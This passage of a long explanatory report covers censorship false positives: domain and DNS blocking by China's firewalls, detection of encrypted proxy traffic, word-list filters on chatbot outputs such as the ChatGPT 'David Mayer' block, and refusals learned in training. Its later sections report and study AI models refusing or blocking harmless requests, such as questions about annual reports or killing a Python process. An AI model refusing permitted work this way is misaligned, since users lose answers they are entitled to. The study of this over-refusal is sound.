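Much of the difference came from rules that blocked whole suffixes. Australian companies usually register names under .com.au, and the Henan firewall at times blocked *.com.au. On 1 and 2 February 2024 it blocked all 5,334 names under .com.au in a list of the million most popular sites. Later that month it blocked all 2,075 under South Africa's .co.za and all 1,547 under Britain's .org.uk. These patterns are too broad, even with the dot correctly placed, because thousands of unrelated owners share each suffix, as they can share an IP address.

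Among the million popular sites, the median block lasted 21 days in Henan, compared with 256 days for the GFW, the full length of the measurements. The figure of 4.2 million counts every domain the Henan firewall blocked at least once, so it gives little indication of how many were blocked at the same time. Of the million popular sites, the Henan firewall blocked 175,925 at some point but only about 25,000 on 14 November 2024. Because of a flaw in how it read packets, it may also have stopped only about a fifth of the connections its rules covered.

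### Error or policy?

Wu and colleagues describe the suffix blocks as possible overblocking and say they don't know why the firewall repeatedly imposed and lifted them. A single mistake can't explain the pattern, because the operators removed at least 112 suffix rules within four weeks in late 2023, and the block on *.com.au returned at least twice in the following months.

Some of the blocking looks deliberate. The Henan firewall blocked 1,002 names containing ".gov", including texas.gov and seattle.gov, while the GFW blocked 83. Business sites also made up 27% of the Henan list but only 15% of the GFW's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the authorities may have wanted to limit economic information after a local banking scandal led to mass protests in 2022. The business figure is weak evidence for this, because suffixes like .com.au and .co.za exist for companies, and a rule that blocks all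 of .com.au will block many businesses whatever its purpose.

The suffix rules also make it harder to tell whether Henan's firewall had the GFW's old flaw of rules without a dot at the front. In the usual tests, 36% of its rules appeared to lack the dot, but the true share may be well below that. While *.com.au is in force, the firewall blocks every name with that ending, including an Australian company's name with a random string attached to the front. The company would then appear to have its own rule with a missing dot. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss rules for whole suffixes.

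A third explanation is that provincial officials were unsure what their superiors wanted and blocked too much to avoid blame, as local sources told Radio Free Asia in *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). Zhang Jianan, a network engineer, said they "would rather block more and more than take responsibility". An official who misses a forbidden site may be punished, but one who blocks a harmless site is unlikely to get into trouble. This would explain why the rules were so broad, but it fits less well with how quickly somebody, or some automatic process, evidently removed some of them.

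Outside observers can't settle any of this, and the measurements cover only one internet provider in Henan. Radio Free Asia's sources say that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang have similar systems. Wu and colleagues found no regional firewall in the six provinces and cities they tested besides Henan, but they didn't test those three regions.

### Forged answers outside China

The Henan firewall acts only on connections that start inside the province, so its mistakes mostly affect people there, but the GFW's DNS filter can affect people with no link to China. A user's computer normally sends its DNS query to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many users and stores the answers for a while. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries one of the internet's root servers, then the server responsible for an ending such as .de, and then the site's own name server, traditionally sending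 the full name each time. If any of these queries passes through China and contains a forbidden name, the GFW forges an answer, which the resolver may store and give to everyone who asks.

*The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection* (Sparks, Neo and colleagues, 2012, writing under pseudonyms) traced how this happens. In one example, a user in the United States tries to visit www.epochtimes.de using an American resolver. The resolver's query to the .de server in Germany happens to travel through China, and the user gets a false address, even though the route from the user to the website does not pass through China.

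To find out how common this was, Sparks and colleagues used the GFW's loose patterns. At the time, the rule for www.facebook.com also matched that name followed by a dot and a random string. No such ending exists, so a resolver has to query a root server about it. If the random string is followed by .de, the resolver queries the .de server instead. By choosing the ending, the researchers could test the paths to root servers and to top-level domain servers separately.

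Sparks and colleagues tested 43,842 resolvers outside China that accept queries from anyone, and about 26% received forged answers on at least one route. Most of the forged answers came from routes to the servers for particular domain endings, above all .de. The root servers caused almost none, although people had blamed copies of them in China after an earlier incident in which an operator in Chile noticed false answers. A later study, *Measurement of Globally Visible DNS Injection*, tested 255,002 such resolvers and found that 6% were potentially affected. The samples differ and internet routes change, so the problem may not have shrunk by that much.

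By 2020 the big public resolvers were affected too. Hoang and colleagues found forged answers for 77,000 blocked domains in the caches of popular resolvers, including about 74,700 at Google and 71,600 at Cloudflare. Another cause they identified is that many blocked domains keep their own name servers in China, so queries from abroad have to cross the GFW. About 5,100 of the 41,000 unrelated domains that the GFW had blocked only because of a missing dot also had all their name servers in China, so a badly written rule could make these sites unreliable for the rest of the world.

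The GFW also blocked a Chinese government site in this way. From August 2020 it forged answers for www.beian.gov.cn, where website owners can check the licence they need to operate in China. The site still worked inside the country. Hoang and colleagues first took this for a mistake, but after almost half a year they concluded that China was deliberately keeping foreign visitors out. They may be right, but the rules with missing dots had also survived for years, so the block could have lasted that long without being deliberate. Visitors from abroad could end up on an error page from Facebook, which owned 44% of the false IPv4 addresses that the GFW returned. At other times the site loaded normally, because about 11% of the forged answers reached the researchers' American machine after the real ones.

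## Blocking by resemblance: false positives in the detection of encrypted traffic

Blocking by address or name only works if the censor knows which address or name to block. Many people in China reach blocked sites through a proxy, a server abroad that fetches pages for them, and the connection to the proxy doesn't reveal the name of the site they want. The GFW can block the proxy's address, but it first has to distinguish the proxy from the other servers that people in China connect to.

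Popular proxy tools such as Shadowsocks and VMess make detection harder by encrypting every byte they send. Ordinary encrypted web traffic uses TLS, which opens with a partly readable exchange in a standard format. A fully encrypted connection looks random from its first byte, and the tools' designers hoped this would leave a censor nothing to recognise.

On 6 November 2021, users in China began to report that these proxies had stopped working. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) found that the GFW had started to block connections simply because they looked random. This blocking continued until March 2023.

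### Exempting the ordinary

The researchers rented servers in Beijing and sent data to their own servers in the United States, varying the data to learn what the GFW let through. The GFW checked the first data packet from the user and exempted the connection if the packet showed any of several signs of ordinary traffic. These signs included opening like a common protocol, containing enough readable text, and having a clearly uneven mix of ones and zeros, which random data rarely has. The GFW treated all other connections as suspected proxies, and the researchers found no rule that described a proxy itself.

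A filter built this way wrongly blocks any harmless kind of traffic that its designers forgot or did not know about. When Wu and colleagues sent short strings of Chinese characters through the GFW, it blocked them because its exemption for readable text covered only the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The researchers suggest that connections which open with plain Chinese text may be too rare to matter, or that recognising them would have complicated the system.

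When a connection met the rule, the GFW dropped the user's packets to that port on that server for two or three minutes. It had previously used active probing to check suspected servers before blocking them. The new system skipped that step and blocked on an unconfirmed inference from a single packet. In more than 99% of the researchers' tests, no probe arrived before the block.

### 1.7 billion connections in Colorado

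Because nobody outside the GFW can count its mistakes at the border, Wu and colleagues ran the rules they had inferred on a copy of the traffic entering and leaving the University of Colorado Boulder. Of the 1.7 billion connections they checked between July and September 2022, the rules would have blocked 9.7 million, or about 0.6%.

The researchers regard most of these as false positives, partly because people on an American campus have little reason to use tools for evading Chinese censorship. They also recorded the first six bytes of each connection that the rules would have blocked. Six random bytes can take about 281 trillion values, so 9.7 million fully encrypted connections would probably not produce any repeats. But one six-byte opening occurred 479,000 times and another 427,000 times. The repeats suggest that these connections used ordinary protocols with fixed headers, although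 the researchers couldn't identify many of the protocols.

The data support an even stronger conclusion, because the 9.7 million connections had only 442,928 different openings. If proxies' openings almost never repeat, there can't have been many more than 442,928 proxy connections, which is less than 5% of the total.

Jackson Sippe, one of the researchers, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that most of the traffic belonged to torrent file-sharing services, and that the censor may have wanted to block it anyway. In that case, the rule targeted more than proxies, and its false positive rate was lower than 0.6%.

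The figure also depends on how well the inferred rules match the real ones. To check, Wu and colleagues added random data to each of the 442,928 openings and sent the results from Beijing through the GFW. The GFW blocked all but one, and that one revealed an exemption they had missed. This is good evidence that they had found nearly all the exemptions that depend on a connection's first bytes. The test is weaker evidence about exemptions that depend on the rest of the packet, because the researchers had replaced the rest with random data. If they missed any exemptions, the true rate would be lower. Traffic crossing China's border may also differ from an American university's, which could make the true rate higher or lower.

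### The base-rate problem

A false positive rate of 0.6% sounds low, but precision also depends on how common the target is. Let π be the base rate, here the share of all connections that go to proxies. Let t be the detection rate, the share of proxy connections that the filter blocks, and f the false positive rate. The filter then rightly blocks a share πt of all connections and wrongly blocks a share (1 − π)f, so that

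precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a million connections cross the border, 0.1% of them go to proxies, and the filter blocks every proxy connection. It correctly blocks 1,000 connections, but it also blocks 0.6% of the other 999,000, which is 5,994. Precision is 1,000 out of 6,994, or about 14%, so about six of every seven blocks are mistakes.

Only f was measured, while π and t are assumptions. The value of t is reasonable for tools that had not yet adapted, since *Sharing a modified Shadowsocks*, by GFW Report, a group that studies Chinese censorship, described false negatives as "almost negligible" in October 2022. The base rate, π, is much less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. If π were 0.01%, precision would be under 2%. Precision would reach 50%, with as many correct blocks as wrong ones, only if about 0.6% of connections went to proxies.

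Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, measured how the base rate affects an existing detector for Tor's disguised connections, using some 54 million ordinary traffic flows from a university's wireless network. The detector's precision fell from 97% when half of all flows were disguised Tor traffic to 3% when 0.1% were, a base rate they regard as conservatively high.

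This fall follows from the formula. With equal numbers of proxy and ordinary flows, a precision of 97% means f is about 3% of t. If that ratio stays the same and π is 0.1%, precision is 3%. The detector still distinguished the two kinds of traffic equally well, but there were now 999 ordinary flows for every proxy flow. The same arithmetic applies to any filter that looks for something rare, including a safety classifier on an AI model.

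If one connection in 1,000 is proxy traffic, even a filter that catches every proxy must wrongly block no more than about one harmless connection in 9,000 for 90% of the connections it blocks to be proxies. The GFW's rule would have blocked about 0.6% of harmless connections, or one in 167. Wails and colleagues found that a censor could do much better by judging servers instead of single flows. When they combined the evidence from up to 38 flows to each server, their tests produced no false positives and still found every proxy. The GFW limited its blocking in two other ways.

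### Blocking a quarter of the matches

The GFW blocked only some of the connections that matched its rule. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same random data to an affected server, each attempt had a 26.3% chance of triggering a block, regardless of earlier attempts. They inferred this from 109,489 addresses by counting how many connections to each one succeeded before the GFW blocked it.

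In the example of a million connections, blocking only a random share of matches cuts the wrong blocks from 5,994 to about 1,576 and the right ones from 1,000 to 263. Precision stays at 14% because both numbers fall by the same factor. Random selection can therefore reduce the total harm a filter does without making any given block more likely to be right.

Even the reduction in harm is smaller than it looks, because each block also stops later connections from the same user to the same port. In one of the researchers' experiments, a machine in Beijing spent three weeks in 2022 trying to send random data to an affected server in San Francisco, making about 170,000 attempts on each port, roughly one every eleven seconds. The GFW stopped more than 80% of the attempts, letting only about 30,000 through, although each attempt had only about a one in four chance of triggering a block.

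At a blocking rate of 26.3%, a block begins after about four connections on average, and at one attempt every eleven seconds, about 16 more fail before it ends. Shadowsocks users would have had much the same experience, because Shadowsocks opens a new connection for each one it relays. So would someone using a harmless program that kept reconnecting to one server with opening data the GFW didn't recognise. The random choice mainly protected people who connected only occasionally. The figure of 1,576 leaves out every connection that failed because of an earlier block.

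### Blocking only where proxies are common

The GFW also limited the rule by applying it to only some addresses. In May 2022, Wu and colleagues scanned a tenth of the IPv4 address space for servers that accepted web connections, then sent them random data from nine machines in Beijing. They repeated the test with data that the GFW was known to allow, to exclude servers that were failing for other reasons. Of the 5.5 million addresses with a clear result, 98% were unaffected.

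The researchers divided the address space into ranges of at most 4,096 neighbouring addresses and found that the GFW applied its rule to nearly all the addresses in a range or to almost none. The affected ranges belonged to companies that rent out virtual servers, on which any customer can set up a proxy. The rule covered most of the ranges of some companies, such as Alibaba's American business, but only some of those belonging to Amazon and DigitalOcean. The addresses of the CDNs Cloudflare and Akamai were largely unaffected.

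This restraint does raise precision, because it changes the base rate. If 5% of the connections to the chosen ranges go to proxies, and t and f stay the same, precision is about 90%. Suppose that 10,000 of the million connections go to these ranges, and that 500 of these are proxy connections, half of all the proxy connections in the example:

| Where the rule applies | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
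|---|---|---|---|
| All connections | 1,000 | 5,994 | 14% |
| A random 26.3% of all connections | 263 | 1,576 | 14% |
| Connections to the chosen ranges | 500 | 57 | 90% |
| A random 26.3% of connections to those ranges | 132 | 15 | 90% |

The censor avoids 99% of its false positives by giving up half of its targets. The traffic shares, including the 5%, are invented, and nobody outside the GFW knows the real ones. The false positive rate may also be higher in these ranges than on the campus as a whole, because people who rent servers are more likely to run unusual software. If it were 3% instead of 0.6%, precision would fall to about 64%.

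A harmless connection to one of the chosen ranges is still as likely to match the blocking rule as before. The harm falls entirely on people who use servers at a few hosting companies, much as blocking an address affects everyone who shares it. A small business whose software uses its own unusual protocol could lose its Chinese users because it rented a server from a company popular with people who run proxies.

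### How much the censor cares about false positives

Wu and colleagues conjecture that these restraints may support an older claim that censors put more weight on avoiding false positives than on catching every target. Wails and colleagues say only that researchers commonly assume this, and no document from the GFW's operators confirms it.

Anonymous, Bock and colleagues published the first report on the new blocking, based on tests in November and December 2021. They made the fullest case that the censor did not yet fully trust the new system and might still be testing it. They pointed out that it affected few hosting companies and that its exemptions were so generous that the GFW must have missed some real proxies. The blocks were also short and applied to one user at a time, whereas the GFW had sometimes blocked a proxy's whole address for weeks after confirming it by active probing.

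Much of this evidence also fits a censor who only wants to save money. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring three quarters of the connections means examining fewer packets. Ignoring 98% of addresses has the same effect. Broad exemptions also let the GFW pass most traffic after a quick check. Wu and colleagues report that the TLS exemption alone covered 89% of the traffic in the campus data.

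Resource limits don't so easily explain why the blocks applied to one user at a time. Blocking a server for everyone takes one record, while blocking it separately for each user takes many. The GFW also seemed to have limited room for these records. When the researchers triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server, about 40% of the blocks lasted only ten seconds. A censor confident that the server was a proxy could have saved space by blocking it for the whole country. However, the GFW's short blocks after forbidden names also apply to a single user, so its engineers may have reused an existing design.

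Any preference the censor has for avoiding mistakes has limits, since the GFW blocked all connections with encrypted SNI in 2020. Anonymous and colleagues noticed that the newer rule appeared two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and suggested that the censor may tolerate more false positives at politically sensitive times. The blocking ended in March 2023, the month Xi Jinping began a new term as president. But most of the 16 months in between were not especially sensitive, so the dates only weakly support a political explanation.

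The choice of address ranges is the best evidence that the censor was trying to limit mistakes. If it had only wanted to save work, it could have exempted addresses at random. Instead, it applied the rule to ranges where proxies were likely and exempted the big content delivery networks. But a censor with limited equipment might choose the same ranges to catch as many proxies as possible, so the conjecture remains plausible but unproven.

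### After March 2023

The system no longer worked this way when researchers last tested it directly. In a follow-up to their paper, Wu and colleagues found that the GFW was still blocking random-looking traffic on 7 March 2023 and had stopped by 15 March. They tested 142,827 addresses that the rule had previously affected. About 6,000 still looked blocked on the first pass, which the researchers attributed to network failures.

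They don't say why it stopped. It may have stopped because the rule had become less useful. In January 2022, proxy developers, some with millions of users, had begun changing their tools so that the rule no longer matched them. Each change lowers t but leaves f unchanged. If the filter caught only a tenth of the proxy connections in the chosen ranges, its precision there would fall from 90% to about 47%, and the censor would wrongly block just as many other connections while stopping far fewer proxy connections.

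Later work doesn't report that the blocking has resumed. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the commercial proxy services that many Chinese users now rely on. It still lists passive traffic analysis among the GFW's methods, but it cites earlier research for this and did not test the rule again.

Censorship equipment can still judge traffic by resemblance in other ways. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) reports that leaked code from Geedge Networks identifies proxies by the sizes and directions of their packets. Geedge is the Chinese equipment maker whose files also supplied domain names for the DNS tests. The code doesn't show whether the GFW itself uses this method, or how often the method makes mistakes.

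Hussain and colleagues also tested a published technique that recognises one encrypted connection carried inside another. It detected more than 85% of ordinary proxy traffic at a false positive rate of 1%, which they call generous to the censor. If 0.1% of connections were proxy traffic, only about 8% of the connections it flagged would be proxies, compared with 14% for the GFW's cruder rule.

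## Word lists on AI outputs: names and phrases that stop an answer

Word lists on AI outputs match strings, as the GFW does with domain names. A domain name is fixed before the GFW checks it, but the lists check text that a model is still generating and would word differently if the user asked again.

Suppose a provider has put a former mayor's name on its word list. The model writes its answer token by token, and a name may take several tokens, so the filter has to search all the text so far, not just the newest token. It can't find a match until the name is complete. The provider may then cut the answer off, erase it or replace it with a prepared message. A user who asks for a long history of the town can lose the answer because one sentence names the mayor.

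A rule for "Hood" that ignores word boundaries also matches "childhood", much as the GFW's rules without a dot matched unrelated domains. Matching only whole words prevents this, but no rule based on a name alone can separate two people who share it. A match also doesn't show whether the sentence accuses the person, defends them or quotes somebody who mentioned them, because that depends on the surrounding words, which the rule ignores.

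### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chat ended if a prompt contained the name, and the same happened with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley of George Washington University and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who co-authored the 2002 survey of the GFW.

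When users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began to answer, stopped partway, erased the text and displayed an error, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Another article in the database attributes such errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The erased half-answers support that explanation, because a filter on prompts would have stopped the model before it wrote anything. An answer about a person nearly always repeats the name, so to most users an output filter would have looked like a ban on mentioning the name. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user changed their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot refused to acknowledge it.

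OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed the company had fixed the fault. By that account, the filter correctly applied a list that wrongly included the name.

OpenAI did not say which David Mayer the entry referred to, if any, and the filter applied to everyone with that name. Futurism repeats guesses that a Chechen member of ISIS had used the name as an alias, or that somebody had made a request under the European "right to be forgotten". Mind Matters points out that Zittrain has often spoken about that right, and that another person on the list, Guido Scorza, sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. None of this shows that any of these people asked OpenAI for a block.

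The reason for blocking Brian Hood's name is much clearer. In 2023 ChatGPT claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood had worked there but, according to his lawyers, was the one who alerted the authorities. The lawyers were considering a defamation suit. His name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked.

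OpenAI's likely aim was to stop ChatGPT from repeating a false accusation against one man. A rule that matches his name is a poor substitute for that aim:

| What the model might write | Harmful? | Effect of a rule for "Brian Hood" |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim, with his name | Yes | Stopped |
| The true account, that he reported the bribery | No | Stopped |
| A remark about another man called Brian Hood | No | Stopped |
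| The false claim, identifying him only by his job | Yes | Let through |

The second row shows that the rule overblocks even if only one person has the name. The rule also hides the correction from anyone who has heard the false story and asks ChatGPT whether it is true.

Such a rule can also affect users who have no interest in the listed person. If a user asks for a summary of a class register or a contract, and the summary repeats a listed name, the user loses the whole summary.

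After OpenAI fixed the error for "David Mayer", The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced it, including Hood, Turley, Zittrain and a David Faber. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since unblocked these names.

### China's keyword libraries and question banks

Chinese standards for AI services call for a much longer word list, but they also limit how often a model may refuse questions it ought to answer. The figures first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Companies use this document to assess their services before registering them with the government. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute. The successor national standard, the State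 Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same figures:

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | At most 5% refused |

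To measure the two rates, the provider draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank.

The keyword library must cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that covers inciting subversion, harming the national image and pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider chooses how to distribute the remaining 7,500. The provider should update the library at least once a week.

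Neither document orders a service to stop every answer that contains a keyword. Providers use keywords, among other methods, to clean training data, check samples of a model's answers and detect forbidden input from users. The 2025 standard also requires models running on a user's device to review their output with "technologies such as keyword libraries". Under the 2024 document, providers also had to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard keeps the penalty but lets providers decide how many violations trigger it. If a provider counts violations by keywords alone, a user could lose access over several harmless sentences.

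In the 2024 document, the refusal rates are requirements, but the sizes of the library and the banks are recommendations, which don't affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard moves all these figures to an appendix marked "for Reference". Its main text requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

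The bank of questions that a model must not refuse officially limits over-broad filtering. It has at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Many of these questions will contain the same words as forbidden ones. A provider that blocked every prompt containing a sensitive keyword would probably pass the test for forbidden questions but fail the test for questions that must not be refused. China has published no comparable limit for the GFW.

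A model can meet this limit, however, while refusing every question on one subject. Suppose a model refuses all questions about heroic martyrs and answers everything else, and 20 of the 500 questions in the bank are on that subject. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them on average, and the standard allows 15 refusals, so the model would usually pass. Providers also write the questions themselves, so they can choose easy ones.

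In both documents, the 5% limit applies to the model. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. On a literal reading, the limit may therefore not cover answers that a separate filter later deletes. However, the general duty to answer all other questions falls on the service provider.

Even a service that meets both rates could wrongly refuse many questions. If 1% of the questions it receives are forbidden, and it refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the questions it refuses will be forbidden ones. The real figure should be higher, because everyday questions about recipes or homework are much further from forbidden subjects than the questions in the bank.

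### Refused by the model or deleted by a filter

Most studies of political censorship in Chinese models count refusals without establishing their cause. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics explains much of it. But a user who reads "Sorry, I can't answer your question" can't tell whether the model generated that sentence or a filter inserted it.

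Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, identified the filter's share by recording the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and the browser. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions and translated each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they put all 240 versions to each service five times. They counted only blocks by outer filters, not refusals that a model had learned in training:

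| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share of the service's blocks that hit an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | 11% |

The other blocks stopped the question or, on three of the services, the web search before the answer. The researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so these figures are not error rates.

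One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" In one test, Qwen's server sent the browser a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its answers in at least four of five runs in each language. Chinese officials are unlikely to object to the fact that Xi leads China, so the name itself probably triggered the filter.

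DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs, but blocks on answers varied. Ablove and colleagues counted 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a particular question at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them. A fixed rule gives the same result on the same text, but a model words its answer differently each time and may or may not use a listed phrase. A user who asks the same harmless question twice may therefore get an answer once and a block the other time.

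The outer filters seem to rely heavily on keywords. Every blocked question contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the block by itself. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but largely different ones in English. Qwen blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, yet usually answered the same questions in Chinese. A filter that recognised the subject would probably have treated the languages more alike. A classifier can also react strongly to single phrases, so the tests don't prove that the services use simple lists.

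Four of the services blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both Chinese scripts. The phrase is code for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Someone who wants to know what it means has to type it, and a string rule can't distinguish that person from someone using it to discuss the crackdown. Whether the block is an error depends on the censor's aim, which may include keeping newcomers from learning the meaning.

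Models also suppress material without a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found more words related to the prompt in the reasoning than in the answer on nearly all of the 99 topics it compared. A filter that deletes whole answers would not produce answers that leave out only some material.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how much a few words in a request affect whether a model refuses it. They wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests, such as for help with a petition, in versions that differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the versions set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. They also refused 42% of requests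 that criticised a government without organising anyone. American models refused far less often, but they still refused 23% of the versions set in China, compared with none of those set in a foreign democracy.

A filter that blocked Chinese place names would produce a similar gap, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by outer filters as refusals. But a further test makes a word list on prompts unlikely. The researchers gave the Chinese models the same requests, in Chinese, and asked them only to classify how far each one would help people to organise. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each completed 432 of these tasks without a refusal, although the prompts still contained the place names and political terms. The refusals to help therefore probably came from the models themselves or from a filter on their answers. They may also be intended, since a Chinese censor would see a petition in Shanghai differently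 from one in Atlanta, even if the requests differ by only a few words.

### Annual reports that mention Xi Jinping

Business questions give a cleaner measure of error, because no plausible political rule forbids asking about a company's revenue. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Each prompt combined a question on a topic such as cash flow with passages from the report. The eight models from Chinese companies refused 18 of their 23,736 prompts, or 0.08%, and the other twelve refused none.

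The refusals clustered around a few reports. Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, quotes a speech by Xi Jinping in its report, and all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about it with the error "Content Exists Risk". Zhipu's GLM 5 refused two questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruptions from protests in Hong Kong. It also refused one about a Thai company for no apparent reason. The sensitive words came from the documents, not from the people asking the questions.

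Kimi K2.6 shows that such a filter can be separate from the model. Through the developer's own connection, Kimi refused 20 questions as "high risk". Six of them were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive that Spörer could find. Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through another company's service. The 0.08% figure counts those 20 questions as answered, and it includes three other models that Spörer reached only through outside services. On the developers' own connections there were 38 refusals. If all 2,967 questions also went to Kimi's own connection, that is 38 out of 14,835 attempts, or about 0.26%.

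That rate is still low, mainly because most annual reports contain no sensitive phrases for such a filter to match, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a report does contain one. All of the DeepSeek models' refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, so an analyst who covers that company would probably see them far more often than most users.

Commercial filters outside China also stop harmless questions about people. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analyses 156,486 answers from 14 model set-ups to the prompt "Tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. The paper separates refusals the model worded itself from error messages and stock replies, which it attributes to outside filters.

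Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned error messages. Gemini returned them far more often with its adjustable safety filters at their default settings than with those filters off. At the default settings, it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The two set-ups used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference in refusals. The error messages also don't show whether a blocklisted term or a classifier's score stopped an answer. Google has since turned these filters off by default for newer models.

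The count of refusals also includes some errors. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name belonged to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The model that Noels and colleagues used to sort the answers recorded this as a refusal, although Gemini had distinguished between two people with the same name, which a word list can't do.

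## Refusals learned in training: harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A programmer may ask an AI model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. A filter that blocks the word "kill" would block this question. A model trained to refuse harmful requests doesn't use a word list, but it may still refuse because the question resembles questions about killing people. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents 250 harmless prompts of this sort and reports that some models refused many of them. It attributes these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole request.

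They suspected that the training data was the cause. If "killing" appears there almost only in harmful requests, a model can reproduce the examples correctly by refusing whenever the word comes up. They couldn't check this because the developers had not published their data. Other researchers have since tested the idea by training models themselves.

### How refusals spread during training

Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it on example prompts paired with the answers they want. Each step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted answer more likely. For safety, developers include harmful prompts paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe such training as minimising

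loss = α × (error on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless prompts)

The first error is large when the model is unlikely to refuse, and the second is large when it is unlikely to give the helpful answer in the example. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each error counts.

This formula doesn't identify which part of a harmful prompt justifies the refusal. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is objectionable, but the training also links refusal to asking for help and to making a video. The researchers call these harmless parts of the prompt "refusal triggers".

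To test the effect, GPT-4o removed the harm from harmful training prompts and kept everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts before safety training and 71% after training with α at 0.2. Refusals fell to 45% when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to keep less of the original content. With α at 1, so that the model was trained only on refusals, it refused 96% of even the versions least like the originals. Helpful examples in the training data therefore considerably reduce the spread of refusals to harmless requests, but don't prevent it.

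Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusals reach some harmless prompts more than others. Suppose a training step teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt x. For another prompt x′,

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are. A prompt's gradient describes how the model's output to that prompt would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two prompts have similar gradients, an adjustment that makes the model more likely to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

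Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests, using only the first token of each answer. K between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high when safety training began and stayed high. This suggests that the base model already treated them as similar before it was trained to refuse. As training continued, refusals of both rose together. In one small model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form temporarily reached about 10%.

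### The effect of "I'm sorry"

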